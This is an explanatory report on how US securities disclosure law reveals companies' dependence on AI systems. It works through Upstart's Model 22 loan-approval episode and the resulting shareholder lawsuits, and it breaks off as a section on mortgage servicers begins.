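# Securities Disclosure Law and Companies' Dependence on AI Systems

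## What US securities law makes companies disclose

Securities disclosure law requires companies that sell shares or bonds to the public to tell investors about their business, finances and risks. In the United States, it is based on the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The federal securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), writes the detailed requirements and enforces them. The law mostly leaves companies free to take whatever business risks they like, provided they do not mislead investors.

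Many companies now give AI systems work that used to need an employee's judgement, such as deciding who gets a loan. AI dependence here means how much a company's operations or results would suffer if an AI system failed, got worse or was withdrawn. Whether disclosure law reveals that dependence is a separate question from whether it creates safety pressure, meaning any push on managers to test, monitor, limit or back up the system.

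Suppose a lender listed on a US stock exchange uses a model to approve most of its loans. Where in its filings would an investor learn this, and what would require the lender to disclose it? The investor might want to know four things: whether the lender uses AI at all, how much of the business depends on it, who supplies the model, and what happens if the model fails. A lender can disclose one of these without disclosing the others. If it says only "We use machine learning in underwriting," an investor cannot tell whether the model decides 5% of applications or 95%.

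### The filings

A company's first public share sale begins with a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Most of the statement is the prospectus, the document that offers the securities to investors. The SEC requires the prospectus to include risk factors, which are passages that warn investors of material risks, according to *Risk Factors*, the law firm Cooley's guide for companies going public.

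Once public, a company files an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. The quarterly reports need to include only material changes to the company's risk factors, according to Lexis Practice Advisor, a reference work for lawyers. So a lender that replaces its approval model in May might have nothing to add until the next annual report, unless the new model materially changes the risk. The gap between reports could also grow, because in May 2026 the SEC proposed an optional half-yearly report, Form 10-S. Like the 10-Q, it would cover legal proceedings and changes to risk factors, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*. It was still a proposal in late November, when four Wharton faculty members argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC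 had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

Between periodic filings, a company must file a Form 8-K within days of certain important events. The SEC's list of these events includes the end of an important contract made outside the ordinary course of business and, since 2023, a material cyberattack, but it does not include the failure of an AI model.

### The items that can reach AI

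Regulation S-K, an SEC rule divided into numbered items, largely determines what goes into these documents. Five of those items could require the lender to disclose information about its model.

Item 101 covers the description of the business. Under the SEC's *Subpart 229.100*, a company should describe, to the extent material, "any dependence on revenue-generating activities, key products, services, product families or customers". This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring disclosure of dependence, and it concerns what a company sells and to whom, not the tools it uses to do its work. A lender could fairly treat an approval model as one of the "resources material to" its business, which the item also covers, but the examples given there are raw materials, patents, trademarks and licenses, and the provision was not written with rented models in mind.

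A smaller company that uses the item's simplified version should name its principal suppliers where material, in a line that also covers raw materials. The list for larger companies oddly does not include supplier names. A more useful rule for them is Item 601, on exhibits, which requires a company to file any contract on which its business substantially depends. A lender whose approvals all ran through one vendor's model might have to file the vendor contract, possibly with the price redacted, but would not have to if it could change vendors in a month.

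Disclosure about possible failures falls mostly under Item 105, which covers risk factors. A company must discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky, and explain concisely how each one affects the company or its securities. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. The SEC discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, and requires any they do include to go at the end, under "General Risk Factors". A company may therefore lawfully include a generic warning such as "Our AI systems may produce errors", which could apply equally to a lender, an airline or a food manufacturer.

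Item 303, which governs management's discussion of a company's results, requires the company to report known trends or uncertainties that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on revenue or income. BCLP's *SEC Simplifies MD&A and Related Financial Disclosure Requirements* stresses that the item concerns events and uncertainties "known to management", and Pillsbury's *Amendments to Reg S-K Items Annexes* adds that it covers known events reasonably likely to change the relation between costs and revenues. If the lender's own analysts see that loans approved by the model since spring are defaulting faster than older ones, and the trend is reasonably likely to hurt income materially, the lender must discuss it. But a lender that never compares the model's recent loans with its old ones may have no known trend to report, so the requirement gives managers a poor incentive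 to monitor their models.

Item 103 covers legal proceedings, so it applies after something has gone wrong. A company must describe material pending lawsuits outside its routine litigation, and any such proceedings that it knows a government authority is contemplating. It may leave out a suit that is mainly a claim for damages if the amount is no more than 10% of its current assets, roughly its cash and the other assets it expects to turn into cash within a year. Suits that raise largely the same issues count together toward that limit.

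None of these items mentions AI, and neither does any other item in Regulation S-K (*17 CFR Part 229*). The regulation has separate items for mine safety and cybersecurity, so the SEC does sometimes single out an operational hazard. The cybersecurity item does not cover the lender's model, because it defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence", and a model that makes bad decisions in the job its owner gave it has not gained unauthorized access to anything. *Market Trends 2025/26*, by the Mayer Brown lawyers Pinedo, Breyer and Edrington (2026), confirms that the SEC has adopted no AI-specific disclosure rules for companies that issue securities. No such addition to Regulation S-K was pending in November 2026 either. The amendments that the SEC proposed on November 13 concern executive pay, as described in Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure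 Reforms* (2026).

The SEC is generally moving toward requiring less disclosure. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026), the SEC chair announced a review of the whole regulation, aimed at eliciting material information and no longer compelling companies to disclose immaterial information. The effect of the review therefore depends on what counts as material.

### Materiality

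The U.S. Supreme Court gave the standard definition of a material fact in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a dispute over a shareholder vote. The company's voting materials had reported an investment bank's favorable opinion of a deal but left out unfavorable information from the bank's later letter. The court of appeals had treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this too loose and asked instead whether a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider the missing fact important when deciding how to vote. Bracewell's *Materiality in Review* (2024) quotes the Court's other wording of the test, under which the fact must be substantially likely to have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". Courts apply the same test to decisions to buy or sell securities.

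That definition works well enough for past events. A model failure is usually a possible future event, and the leading case on those is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic Inc. had publicly denied that it was in merger talks when it was, and investors who sold their shares before the merger became public sued. The Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and its significance to the company. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* summarizes this test as probability multiplied by magnitude. Judges weigh the two together without calculating a product, so an unlikely event can be material if it would be ruinous.

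The multiplication is still the clearest way to see what the test leaves out. In an invented example, a lender earns $400 million a year before tax and has current assets of $1.5 billion. A faulty update to its approval model wrongly turns down 40,000 people. They borrow elsewhere at worse rates, and each pays $2,500 more over the life of the loan. The lender loses the $150 of profit it would have made on each of them, spends $1 million on repairs, and faces a one-in-ten chance of a $30 million settlement. Before the event, the chance of such a failure in the coming year was 20%.

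| Invented figures | Cost to borrowers | Cost to the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000 wrong refusals | $100 million | $6 million |
| Repairs to the model | 0 | $1 million |
| One-in-ten chance of a $30 million settlement | 0 | $3 million |
| Expected cost if the failure happens | $100 million | $10 million |
| Expected cost in advance, at a 20% chance of failure | $20 million | $2 million |

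A reasonable investor in the lender looks at the right-hand column. Before any failure, the expected cost is $2 million, or 0.5% of a year's profit. After a failure, it is 2.5% of profit. The lender's lawyers could argue with some confidence that neither figure alters the total mix of information, although 40,000 households have lost ten times what the lender expects to lose. If those households sued together for the full $100 million, the claim would still be below Item 103's limit, which is $150 million for this lender. If they won the $30 million settlement, the lender's total cost would be $37 million, about 9% of profit, and its lawyers would find it harder to argue that the total mix was unchanged.

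Harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it affects the company, such as through a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers. The company's size also matters, for reasons unrelated to safety. If the same model produced the same 40,000 refusals at a bank that earns $40 billion a year, the $10 million would be negligible.

If the error ran the other way, and the update approved 10,000 people who then defaulted at an average loss of $12,000 each, the lender would lose $120 million. That is 30% of its profit and plainly material. The software and the carelessness may be the same in both cases, but here the shareholders bear the loss.

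The more a company's own results depend on a model, the more likely the model's failure is to be material. This is the best argument for expecting securities law to reveal AI dependence. Suppose the lender survives by selling its loans to investment funds, and the funds would stop buying if they lost faith in the model. The wrong refusals might then threaten half the lender's profit, and investors would want to know about even a small probability of that.

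A court would not decide materiality from a table like this one. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug maker argued for a bright-line rule that reports of patients' bad reactions were immaterial unless they were statistically significant. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and returned to the "total mix" test, according to the law firm Proskauer. By the same reasoning, a lender could not dismiss early complaints about its model merely because there were few of them. Similarly, under the SEC's instructions to Item 101, a company reporting on its business segments should weigh qualitative factors, such as whether management has presented something with a minor present impact as important to future profits. If a chief executive tells analysts that the model is the company's future, the company will find it harder to call the model immaterial later.

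But flexibility also helps defendants. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *Hutchison v. Deutsche Bank Securities Inc* (2012) discusses a case in which investors complained that an issuer had not disclosed impairments (drops in value) in its loans. The federal appeals court in New York found the omission immaterial as a matter of law, so no jury needed to hear the claim. By the same reasoning, a company could presumably leave some of its AI model's mistakes undisclosed.

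### Liability for saying too little

A disclosure requirement matters less if nobody can sue over a breach, and the rules on suing are very different for a prospectus than for an annual report.

Section 11 of the Securities Act covers registration statements, including the prospectus. Investors can sue if the document contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits a material fact that the rules required. They need not prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Saying nothing about its model is therefore riskiest for the lender at its first share sale. If its dependence on the model is material, Item 105 requires the lender to disclose it, and investors can sue over the omission alone.

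Investors mostly rely on SEC Rule 10b-5, the general anti-fraud rule under the Exchange Act, to challenge later statements, including annual reports, press releases and remarks on calls with analysts. The rule is harder to use because a plaintiff has to show scienter, roughly an intent to deceive or serious recklessness. Rule 10b-5(b), the part that deals with statements, forbids making untrue statements of material fact and omitting material facts needed to keep the "statements made" from misleading.

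Federal appeals courts had disagreed on whether a company could violate that wording by saying nothing at all. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids in bulk, including a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5%, effective 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that its customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that fuel oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the cap as a known trend and that violating Item 303 was enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5(b).

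The justices unanimously disagreed, holding that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is a statement that misleads because it leaves out a fact needed to understand it. In a pure omission, a company says nothing on a subject and the silence carries no special meaning. The justices relied heavily on the contrast with Section 11, where Congress imposed liability for failing to speak, because the anti-fraud provisions contain nothing similar.

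The ruling has a slightly perverse effect, because a cautious lawyer could conclude that the lender is safest leaving the model out of its annual report. If the lender writes nothing about how it approves loans, its shareholders have no claim under Rule 10b-5(b), even if Item 303 required it to discuss the model's worsening results. If it writes that "experienced credit officers apply strict standards to every application" while a model approves most applications without an officer seeing them, it has told at least a half-truth and perhaps a lie. "AI supports our credit officers" is in between, and a court would want to know how large a role the model plays.

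Moab warned the U.S. Supreme Court that such a ruling would give companies "broad immunity" for fraudulently leaving out what the SEC requires. The Court answered that investors could still sue over half-truths and that the SEC could still enforce Item 303. Patterson Belknap's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*, a note for companies, adds that Section 11 may still reach pure omissions. These points are correct, but Section 11 doesn't help an investor whose complaint is only about an annual report, and enforcement of Item 303 depends on the SEC choosing to bring a case.

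Courts consider some statements, known as puffery, too vague to mislead investors. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Litigation 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) summarizes a borderline case, *Handal v. Innovative Industrial Properties*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2025. A property company had described how it vetted and monitored its tenants and had praised one of them, which then allegedly defrauded it. The court threw out the shareholders' suit because, although the company's diligence may have been "subpar", the company had never promised that it would meet any particular standard of thoroughness. A lender that writes "we carefully test our models" would have a good chance with the same defense. The defense would be less likely to work for "We test every model on 12 months of past loans before release", because someone can check that claim. Companies therefore have some legal reason to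 prefer vaguer statements, even though these tell investors less.

### The safe harbor, and why the warnings are long

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts. In a private suit, a company is not liable for a projection that turns out wrong if it identified the statement as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what could make results differ. The safe harbor does not cover statements of present fact, so it can protect "We expect our model to cut loan losses next year" but not "Our model has cut loan losses". It also does not cover a company's first public share offering, though judges have a similar doctrine of their own, known as "bespeaks caution".

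The warnings usually appear in the risk factors, which therefore have two conflicting purposes, to inform investors and to protect the company from lawsuits. Eth and Greer (2024) observe in *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors* that many companies write pages of risk factors because they believe this lowers their exposure to lawsuits. White & Case's *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors*, which advises companies for the 2026 reporting season, calls well-drafted risk factors "a form of free liability insurance". A company that wants this protection should list as many risks as possible, even though a warning meant to inform investors should pick out the few that matter. An investor who reads an AI risk factor cannot easily tell whether it was written to inform or to protect the company.

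SEC chair Paul Atkins has made this complaint himself, calling risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" in a speech reported in Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). He suggested a separate published list of risks common to most companies, which would work like general terms and conditions. He also suggested a new safe harbor for companies that do not disclose the effects of certain widely publicized events. A general warning about AI errors would be an obvious candidate for the common list. Investors would lose little if it moved there, provided the company-specific warnings stayed in companies' own filings.

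Warnings can also mislead. If the lender's model has already refused thousands of people by mistake, saying that it "could" make mistakes presents a fact as a possibility. The SEC has brought cases over risks that companies described as hypothetical after they had come true, White & Case notes, although the present commission has signaled that it may do so less often. Shareholders also bring such claims. As a defense, Gibson Dunn's *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks* recommends that companies open the risk factors section by stating that it reflects management's opinions about future risks and makes no factual assertions about past events. If courts accept that framing, the statement "our model may fail" would give readers no evidence about whether the model has already failed.

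### Who enforces the rules

The mildest enforcement comes from the SEC staff who review filings. They send a company questions in a comment letter, the company answers or amends its filing, and the SEC later publishes the exchange. The staff could ask the lender what share of its approvals the model makes. Comment letters may be the most useful tool in the system for investors who want to know how much a company depends on AI, because the staff can get the company to replace a vague sentence with a number without having to prove fraud.

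After *Macquarie*, the main threat to a company that omits a required fact from its annual report altogether is the SEC's enforcement division, which investigates and brings cases. The division's interest in AI has so far centered on false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI or what its AI can do. This practice is known as AI-washing, and Pinedo and colleagues name it as a central concern. A lender that overstates its use of an AI model therefore runs a clearer risk than one that says little about a model it cannot operate without.

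Private plaintiffs do much of the remaining enforcement, mostly through securities class actions, in which one or more investors sue on behalf of everyone who traded while the company allegedly misled them. Investors filed 207 federal securities suits in 2025, according to NERA, a consultancy cited by Gibson Dunn. The total was lower than in 2024, but AI-related suits continued to increase. Most of the filings relied on Rule 10b-5. The median settlement was $17 million, the highest in at least a decade, and the average was $40 million. For a mid-sized lender, such a suit could easily cost more than the expected $10 million loss from the model failure itself.

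Only investors who have lost money can bring these suits, so in practice the suits follow a fall in the share price. If a lender's model harms borrowers for years without hurting the lender's results, shareholders have no loss to sue over. The borrowers can't use these rules either, because they bought no securities, so they must rely on lending and consumer-protection law.

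## Upstart: a lender whose approvals depend on an AI model

Upstart Holdings, a California company that went public in 2020, uses AI models to price and approve consumer loans. People apply through its website or through a bank's site that runs Upstart's software. Banks and credit unions make the loans. Of the loans made through Upstart in 2024, institutional investors bought 65% by value, the banks and credit unions kept 25%, and Upstart held 10%, according to Upstart's *Form 10-K* for that year, filed in February 2025.

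Fees brought in $950 million of Upstart's roughly $1.04 billion of revenue in 2025, according to the *Revenue* note in its accounts. Those fees included $793 million of platform and referral fees, which Upstart mostly charges when a loan is made. An ordinary bank that wrongly turns down a good borrower loses a little interest over several years, while Upstart loses a fee straight away. If its models wrongly turn down thousands of people in one summer, the loss shows up in that quarter's revenue. Mistaken refusals are therefore much more likely to be material at Upstart than at most lenders.

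### How an application becomes an offer

An application first has to meet the bank's own rules, such as a minimum credit score or a maximum ratio of debt to income. Upstart applies these rules before running its underwriting models, and it attributes most refusals to the rules. For applicants who pass, one model estimates how likely they are to default in each period of the loan. A pricing model then calculates an interest rate from that estimate and the return the bank wants. For regulatory reasons, Upstart has historically kept rates at or below 35.99% a year, so an applicant whose loan would need a higher rate gets no offer.

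A simplified example shows how small changes in the estimate matter. Suppose a borrower either repays a loan in one payment after a year or defaults and repays nothing. If the lender wants a 10% return and the estimated chance of default is p, the interest rate r must satisfy (1 + r)(1 − p) = 1.10.

| Estimated chance of default | Interest rate needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 15.8% | Offer |
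| 6% | 17.0% | Offer at a higher rate |
| 18% | 34.1% | Offer |
| 20% | 37.5% | No offer |

If the model's estimates of risk rise slightly for everyone, safer applicants face higher rates, and some of them decline the loan. Riskier applicants get no offer. Upstart makes fewer loans and earns less in fees, whether or not borrowers have become riskier.

### What the annual reports disclose

Upstart describes its use of AI in detail in its 10-K for 2024. It reports that it runs about 30 machine learning models. The one that underwrites personal loans uses more than 2,500 variables, and Upstart trained it on nearly 82 million repayment events. Upstart also reports that 91% of the year's loans were "fully automated", up from 87% in 2023.

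Upstart counts a loan as fully automated if it required no human involvement on Upstart's side between the first rate request and the funding of the loan (or, for car loans, the signing of the agreement). The 91% is a share of completed loans, so it excludes people who were refused. An investor worried about mistaken refusals would instead want to know how many applicants met the bank's rules but were turned down by the models.

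The most useful figure on Upstart's dependence on its model is in a risk factor about funding. Upstart has promised some of the investors who buy its loans that it will compensate them, up to a limit, if the loans do worse than it forecast. At the end of 2024, the most it could lose under these and similar arrangements was $459.3 million, or 72% of its 2024 fee revenue, up from $98.5 million a year earlier. The figure shows how much Upstart has staked on its forecasts, but it does not isolate the risk from AI, because a recession could trigger these payments as easily as a faulty model could.

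Elsewhere in the 10-K, Upstart quantifies its dependence on customers. Its three largest lending partners originated 82% of the loans and accounted for 63% of its revenue in fees. The filing has no comparable estimate of what a given error in the models would cost. This difference is roughly what one would expect from the wording of Item 101.

Upstart changed its warnings about the models themselves between its 10-K for 2024 and its 10-K for 2025, filed in February 2026. Between the two filings, the company began using a new version, Model 22, and missed a revenue forecast. Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, a website that compares successive filings, reproduces the later wording.

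| Subject of the warning | 10-K for 2024 | 10-K for 2025 | Specific to Upstart? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans doing worse than forecast | Loans from 13 quarters in a row, from early 2021 to early 2024 | Loans from two quarters, in late 2023 and early 2024 | Yes, in both years |
| Economic downturns | Models "have not been extensively tested" in different types of downturn | Models may predict poorly when the economy is uncertain or changing fast | Partly in the first, hardly in the second |
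| Mistakes in building the models | Errors in design or programming could lead to incorrect approvals or denials | Errors in development, testing or governance could go undetected before release | No |
| Fewer approvals | Rising defaults have reduced approvals before and could again | Almost the same | Partly, because it refers to Upstart's own past |

A simple test of a warning is whether another lender could print it unchanged. No other lender could use Upstart's sentences about particular quarters, and investors can check the claim in them that the models were too optimistic about borrowers for more than three years. The warning about untested models was also informative, because in it Upstart admitted a gap in the evidence. Its replacement would suit almost any company that makes forecasts. The new text on errors in "development, validation, testing, governance, or implementation" is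 longer but no more specific.

Upstart also merged two warnings into one. The 10-K for 2024 had a separate heading for the risk that the models might misjudge the economy. A year later that risk was part of the general warning about ineffective models, even though the company had just lost revenue for that reason. Neither this warning nor the one about approvals mentions Model 22 or the events of 2025. The approvals warning comes closest to covering them, but it describes a fall in approvals as a response to real changes in how borrowers repay. In 2025 management said the models had partly responded to noise.

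Specific warnings do take more upkeep than a general one such as "our models may contain errors", which has no dates to correct. After the second quarter of 2026, Upstart filed an amended quarterly report, *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), solely to correct one date in the list of quarters whose loans were falling short. The corrected list had five quarters, though it covered a slightly different set of loans from the earlier lists.

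### Model 22

Upstart released Model 22 in early May 2025. The model used neural networks throughout, while earlier versions used them only in their base layer. In April 2026, an investor named Anthony Dunn sued the company. His *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) collects most of the public record of what followed the release.

Upstart's conversion rate, roughly the share of people asking for a rate who get a loan, rose from 15.2% in the second quarter of 2024 to 23.9% a year later. On August 5, 2025, the chief executive, Dave Girouard, told analysts that the gains came "first and foremost" from Model 22. The same day, the company raised its full-year forecasts for total revenue from about $1.01 billion to $1.055 billion and for fee revenue from $920 million to $990 million.

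To quantify the improvement, Paul Gu, then the chief technology officer, reported that the model's advantage in "separation accuracy" over a textbook credit model had grown by 17 percentage points. Separation means ranking borrowers correctly from safest to riskiest. A lender also needs calibration, which means getting the level of risk right, so that about 50 of every 1,000 borrowers with an estimated 5% chance of default do default. A model can rank borrowers perfectly and still overestimate the risk of every one of them. Gu's August figure measured ranking, and his later explanation suggests that the problem that summer was mostly calibration.

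The trouble had already begun by the August call. The Upstart Macro Index, the company's published estimate of how much the state of the economy is adding to losses on its loans, rose modestly in July and August. In response, the models approved fewer people, charged somewhat higher rates and offered some borrowers smaller loans. The conversion rate fell to 20.6% in the third quarter. For every 1,000 people who asked for a rate, 33 fewer got a loan than in the spring, even as applications grew.

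Investors found out on November 4, after the market closed. Third-quarter revenue was $277 million, slightly below the company's forecast of about $280 million. Upstart cut its full-year revenue forecast by only 2%, from $1.055 billion to $1.035 billion, but cut its forecast for fee revenue from $990 million to $946 million. The fee forecast is the better measure of the damage because fees are the part of revenue that depends on approvals. Higher expected income from other sources offset about $24 million of the fee shortfall in the total forecast.

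The shares fell 9.71% the next day, to $41.75. With about 98 million shares outstanding, the company lost roughly $440 million in market value, ten times the fee revenue it had removed from its forecast. Investors were evidently worried about more than one bad quarter. Morgan Stanley cut its share price target from $70 to $45 and wanted evidence that both the model and the company's forecasting could handle swings in the index.

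### Management's explanation

Gu gave the fullest account on the November call, as Dunn quotes it. For several years Upstart had tried to build models that respond faster than anyone else's to changes in repayment, including changes within groups such as federal employees or service workers. As a side effect, he said, the system could be "a little overly responsive to the latest changes". Upstart has a lot of data, but its borrowers are still a small sample of the population, so some apparent changes are sampling error.

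Suppose, for illustration, that the true default rate is 1% a month. In a sample of 50,000 borrowers, chance alone will usually produce a measured rate between about 0.91% and 1.09%. In a sample of 2,000, the range is about 0.56% to 1.44%. A model that responds quickly to changes in small groups will therefore sometimes react to chance variation. Averaging over more borrowers or more months reduces that variation but makes the model slower to detect a real downturn.

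Gu said that his team had found techniques to cut the measurement error by about half, and that he expected conversion rates to be less volatile as a result. If it holds up, this is a substantial improvement, because halving sampling error just by collecting more data takes about four times as many borrowers.

Girouard was less apologetic. He said the system was "behaving exactly as it was designed", called the episode a speed bump, and argued that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts. He had some grounds for this, given the 13 quarters of loans that had fallen short of their targets. Underestimating risk leaves banks and investors with bad loans for years, while the company can correct an overestimate within months. But he left out the applicants, who bear much of the harm when the model overestimates risk.

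A third remark is harder to reconcile with the other two. Gu told an analyst that much of the fall in conversion came from "knowingly making a choice with our model" to lean toward caution early in the quarter. He may have meant that someone at Upstart deliberately tightened the settings in July, in which case management knew about the tightening as it happened. Or he may only have meant that the company had chosen, long before, to build a system that tightens automatically, in which case management might have learned of the effect only after the numbers came in.

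### Dunn v. Upstart

Dunn filed his suit on April 7, 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He wants to represent everyone who bought Upstart's securities between May 14, 2025, when the company held an "AI Day" for investors, and November 4. Dunn alleges that Upstart and four executives concealed that Model 22 frequently overreacted to bad economic signals. As a result, according to Dunn, they overstated the model's accuracy and its effect on approvals, and the revenue forecasts were unreliable. His complaint cites no internal documents or former employees and relies on what executives said in public, particularly in November.

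The claims about May look weak. The index did not rise until July, and the second-quarter conversion rate suggests that Model 22 did initially increase approvals, as the company had said it would. Dunn also says "frequently", but the executives discussed a single quarter on the November call. He attributes the problem to Model 22 more confidently than they did, inserting "Model 22" in brackets when he quotes Girouard on the system behaving as designed. But Gu was describing a feature that Upstart had been building "over the last few years", so older versions may have had the same weakness.

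The August 5 statements are much more promising for him. More than a third of the third quarter had passed by then. If executives already knew the model was cutting approvals, it was misleading to credit the model with raising approvals and to increase the revenue forecast on that basis. If they did not know, they made an honest forecast that turned out wrong, and the safe harbor would probably protect the forecast itself.

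Dunn also alleges that Upstart violated Item 303 by failing to report, as a known trend, the model's tendency to overreact. Because of *Macquarie*, he cannot win under Rule 10b-5(b) on that violation alone and has to find a statement that the omission turned into a half-truth. His best candidate is probably in the quarterly report that Upstart filed on August 5, which attributed the rise in conversion mainly to factors that included "underwriting model improvements". A reader could reasonably infer that the model was still helping. Dunn also pleads a scheme to defraud under other parts of Rule 10b-5, which the justices did not address in *Macquarie*.

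So the Item 303 claim adds less than it appears to. Item 303 covers only trends that management knew about, and if management knew in early August that approvals were falling, Dunn has a decent half-truth claim without it. Dunn's best evidence that management knew is Gu's remark about "knowingly" making a choice, and Dunn relies on it heavily.

To show intent, he adds that during the period Girouard sold more than $13.5 million of shares, the chief financial officer sold $1.4 million and Gu sold $344,000. He does not compare these sales with their earlier ones, so it is hard to know whether they were unusual.

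The case went to Judge James Donato, and other investors had until June 8, 2026 to ask to lead it, according to *Upstart Holdings, Inc. (NASDAQ* (2026), a notice from Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents shareholders.

Dunn describes harm only to shareholders. He mentions the lower approvals because they reduced revenue, and does not claim that the model treated anyone unfairly or that any applicant should have had a loan. Some people presumably paid more for credit that summer, or went without it, because of sampling error, and they probably do not know it. Upstart told investors how far conversion fell, but a refused applicant cannot tell from that figure whether the model was wrong about them.

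### The Ohio case

Upstart was already defending a larger suit over its AI. In July 2022, Kevin Crain, a shareholder, sued the company in federal court in the Southern District of Ohio. The plaintiffs allege that Upstart misled investors about the superiority and reliability of its model, and about demand for its loans as market conditions softened, according to Willkie (2023), a law firm that represents one of the other defendants. Willkie says the damages sought could reach $2.2 billion or more, over twice Upstart's 2025 revenue.

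On September 29, 2023, Chief Judge Algenon Marbley dismissed some of the claims against Upstart and its executives and let others go forward. At that stage a judge asks only whether the facts alleged, if true, could amount to a violation, so the ruling did not establish that anything Upstart had said about its model was false. Marbley also dismissed the claims against Third Point, an early investor that the plaintiffs had described as a controlling shareholder.

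The case has moved slowly since, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in Upstart's 10-K for 2025. The court refused in August 2024 to reconsider its ruling. On March 27, 2025, it certified the suit as a class action, which does not decide whether the plaintiffs are right. In September 2025 it allowed an amended complaint that brought Third Point back in. Third Point again asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, and the two sides finished their written arguments in January 2026. When Upstart reported on its second quarter of 2026, the court had not set a hearing. Upstart considers the remaining claims meritless and says it cannot estimate what the case might cost.

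After four years, the suit has led to more suits but no finding about the model. Shareholders filed seven derivative actions, in which they sue directors and executives on the company's behalf, and the courts have paused all of them, in most cases until the main case ends. Most of these plaintiffs ask for changes to Upstart's governance and internal procedures as well as money. These changes are the only remedy sought in any of the Upstart litigation that could directly affect how the company tests or supervises its models, but Upstart's summaries of the complaints do not specify them.

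The two class actions also give Upstart no consistent guidance on how strict its models should be. The Ohio plaintiffs sued as credit conditions worsened, and loans that Upstart made in 2021 and 2022 later proved riskier than its models had estimated. Dunn sued because the models had been too strict. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on litigation against company directors, called the new case surprising because a model seems more likely to cause trouble by approving too many weak borrowers than by approving too few borrowers. The clearer lesson for Upstart is to make fewer confident claims about its models, which would protect the company but leave investors knowing less.

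### How investors found out

Investors who read the 10-K for 2024 knew before Model 22 existed that Upstart depended heavily on its models and that the models' assessments of the economy might be wrong. They could also watch the Upstart Macro Index rise in July and August, but they could not see how strongly the models were responding. Upstart had no obvious duty to disclose this at the time, since a change in a model's behavior does not require a Form 8-K.

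The November press release gave the financial results, and Upstart's executives explained the cause on the earnings call. Girouard raised the subject in his prepared remarks, but the executives gave much of the detail about sampling error, and admitted that the model had perhaps overreacted, in answer to analysts' questions. No SEC rule requires companies to hold these calls, and although the executives could not safely have invented an excuse, they could have said much less.

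The lawsuit came five months later and added legal arguments but no new facts about the model. A suit that survives a motion to dismiss can force a company to hand over internal documents, so litigation may still reveal more about either episode. So far, analysts have got more information from Upstart in an hour than plaintiffs' lawyers have in four years of public filings, although the threat of lawsuits may partly explain the candid answers.

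### Whether any of this changed the model

Upstart changed its models, but the order of events makes it hard to credit disclosure for the change. On November 4, Gu said his team had already done the work on measurement error that quarter. The work came before most investors knew there was a problem and five months before Dunn sued. The obvious motive was lost revenue. Managers also knew they would soon have to report a missed forecast, which may have hastened the work, but the public record doesn't show how much each pressure mattered.

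A further version, Model 25, followed at the end of 2025. In Upstart's *Letter to Shareholders*, Girouard writes that the model added data on past applicants who had gone on to borrow elsewhere. Without such data, a lender learns little about the people it turns away and can keep repeating the same mistaken refusals. He presents the change as a way to win more customers and mentions neither the lawsuits nor the overreaction. He also writes that 2025 was "right on target", which is true if one uses the forecast of $1.01 billion in total revenue and ignores the higher one from August.

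The clearest changes after the episode were in Upstart's reporting. From 2026 it gives only annual forecasts, which it attributes to its long-term focus. It also redefined its conversion rate and recalculated the earlier figures. The rate for the fourth quarter of 2025 was 19.4% under the new definition, up from 18.0% a year before, but investors cannot compare that with the 20.6% announced in November under the old one to see whether approvals had recovered. However, the company began publishing its loan volume monthly, according to Quartr's *Upstart (UPST) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. If it had done so in 2025, investors might have noticed the slowdown by September.

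Annual forecasts give Upstart fewer targets to miss, and so give shareholders fewer occasions to sue. Monthly volumes help investors, but they show only that lending has slowed, not why. The reason mattered again on November 3, 2026, when Upstart cut its revenue forecast for the year from $1.4 billion to $1.35 billion, a larger percentage cut than the one a year earlier. FinancialContent's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) posts better-than-expected sales in Q3 2026, stock soars* (2026) reports that Gu, by then chief executive, said the economy was putting pressure on the near-term outlook. The cut could mean that borrowers had become riskier and the models had correctly tightened lending, or that the models had again tightened it more than the risk warranted. The revenue figures would look much the same in either case.

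## Mortgage servicers and loan pools: AI in back-office operations

Upstart could hardly describe its business to investors without describing its AI models. Many other companies use AI in routine work that investors seldom ask about. Mortgage servicing is a good example because a family can lose its home through a servicer's mistake that has very little financial effect on the servicer.

### What a servicer does

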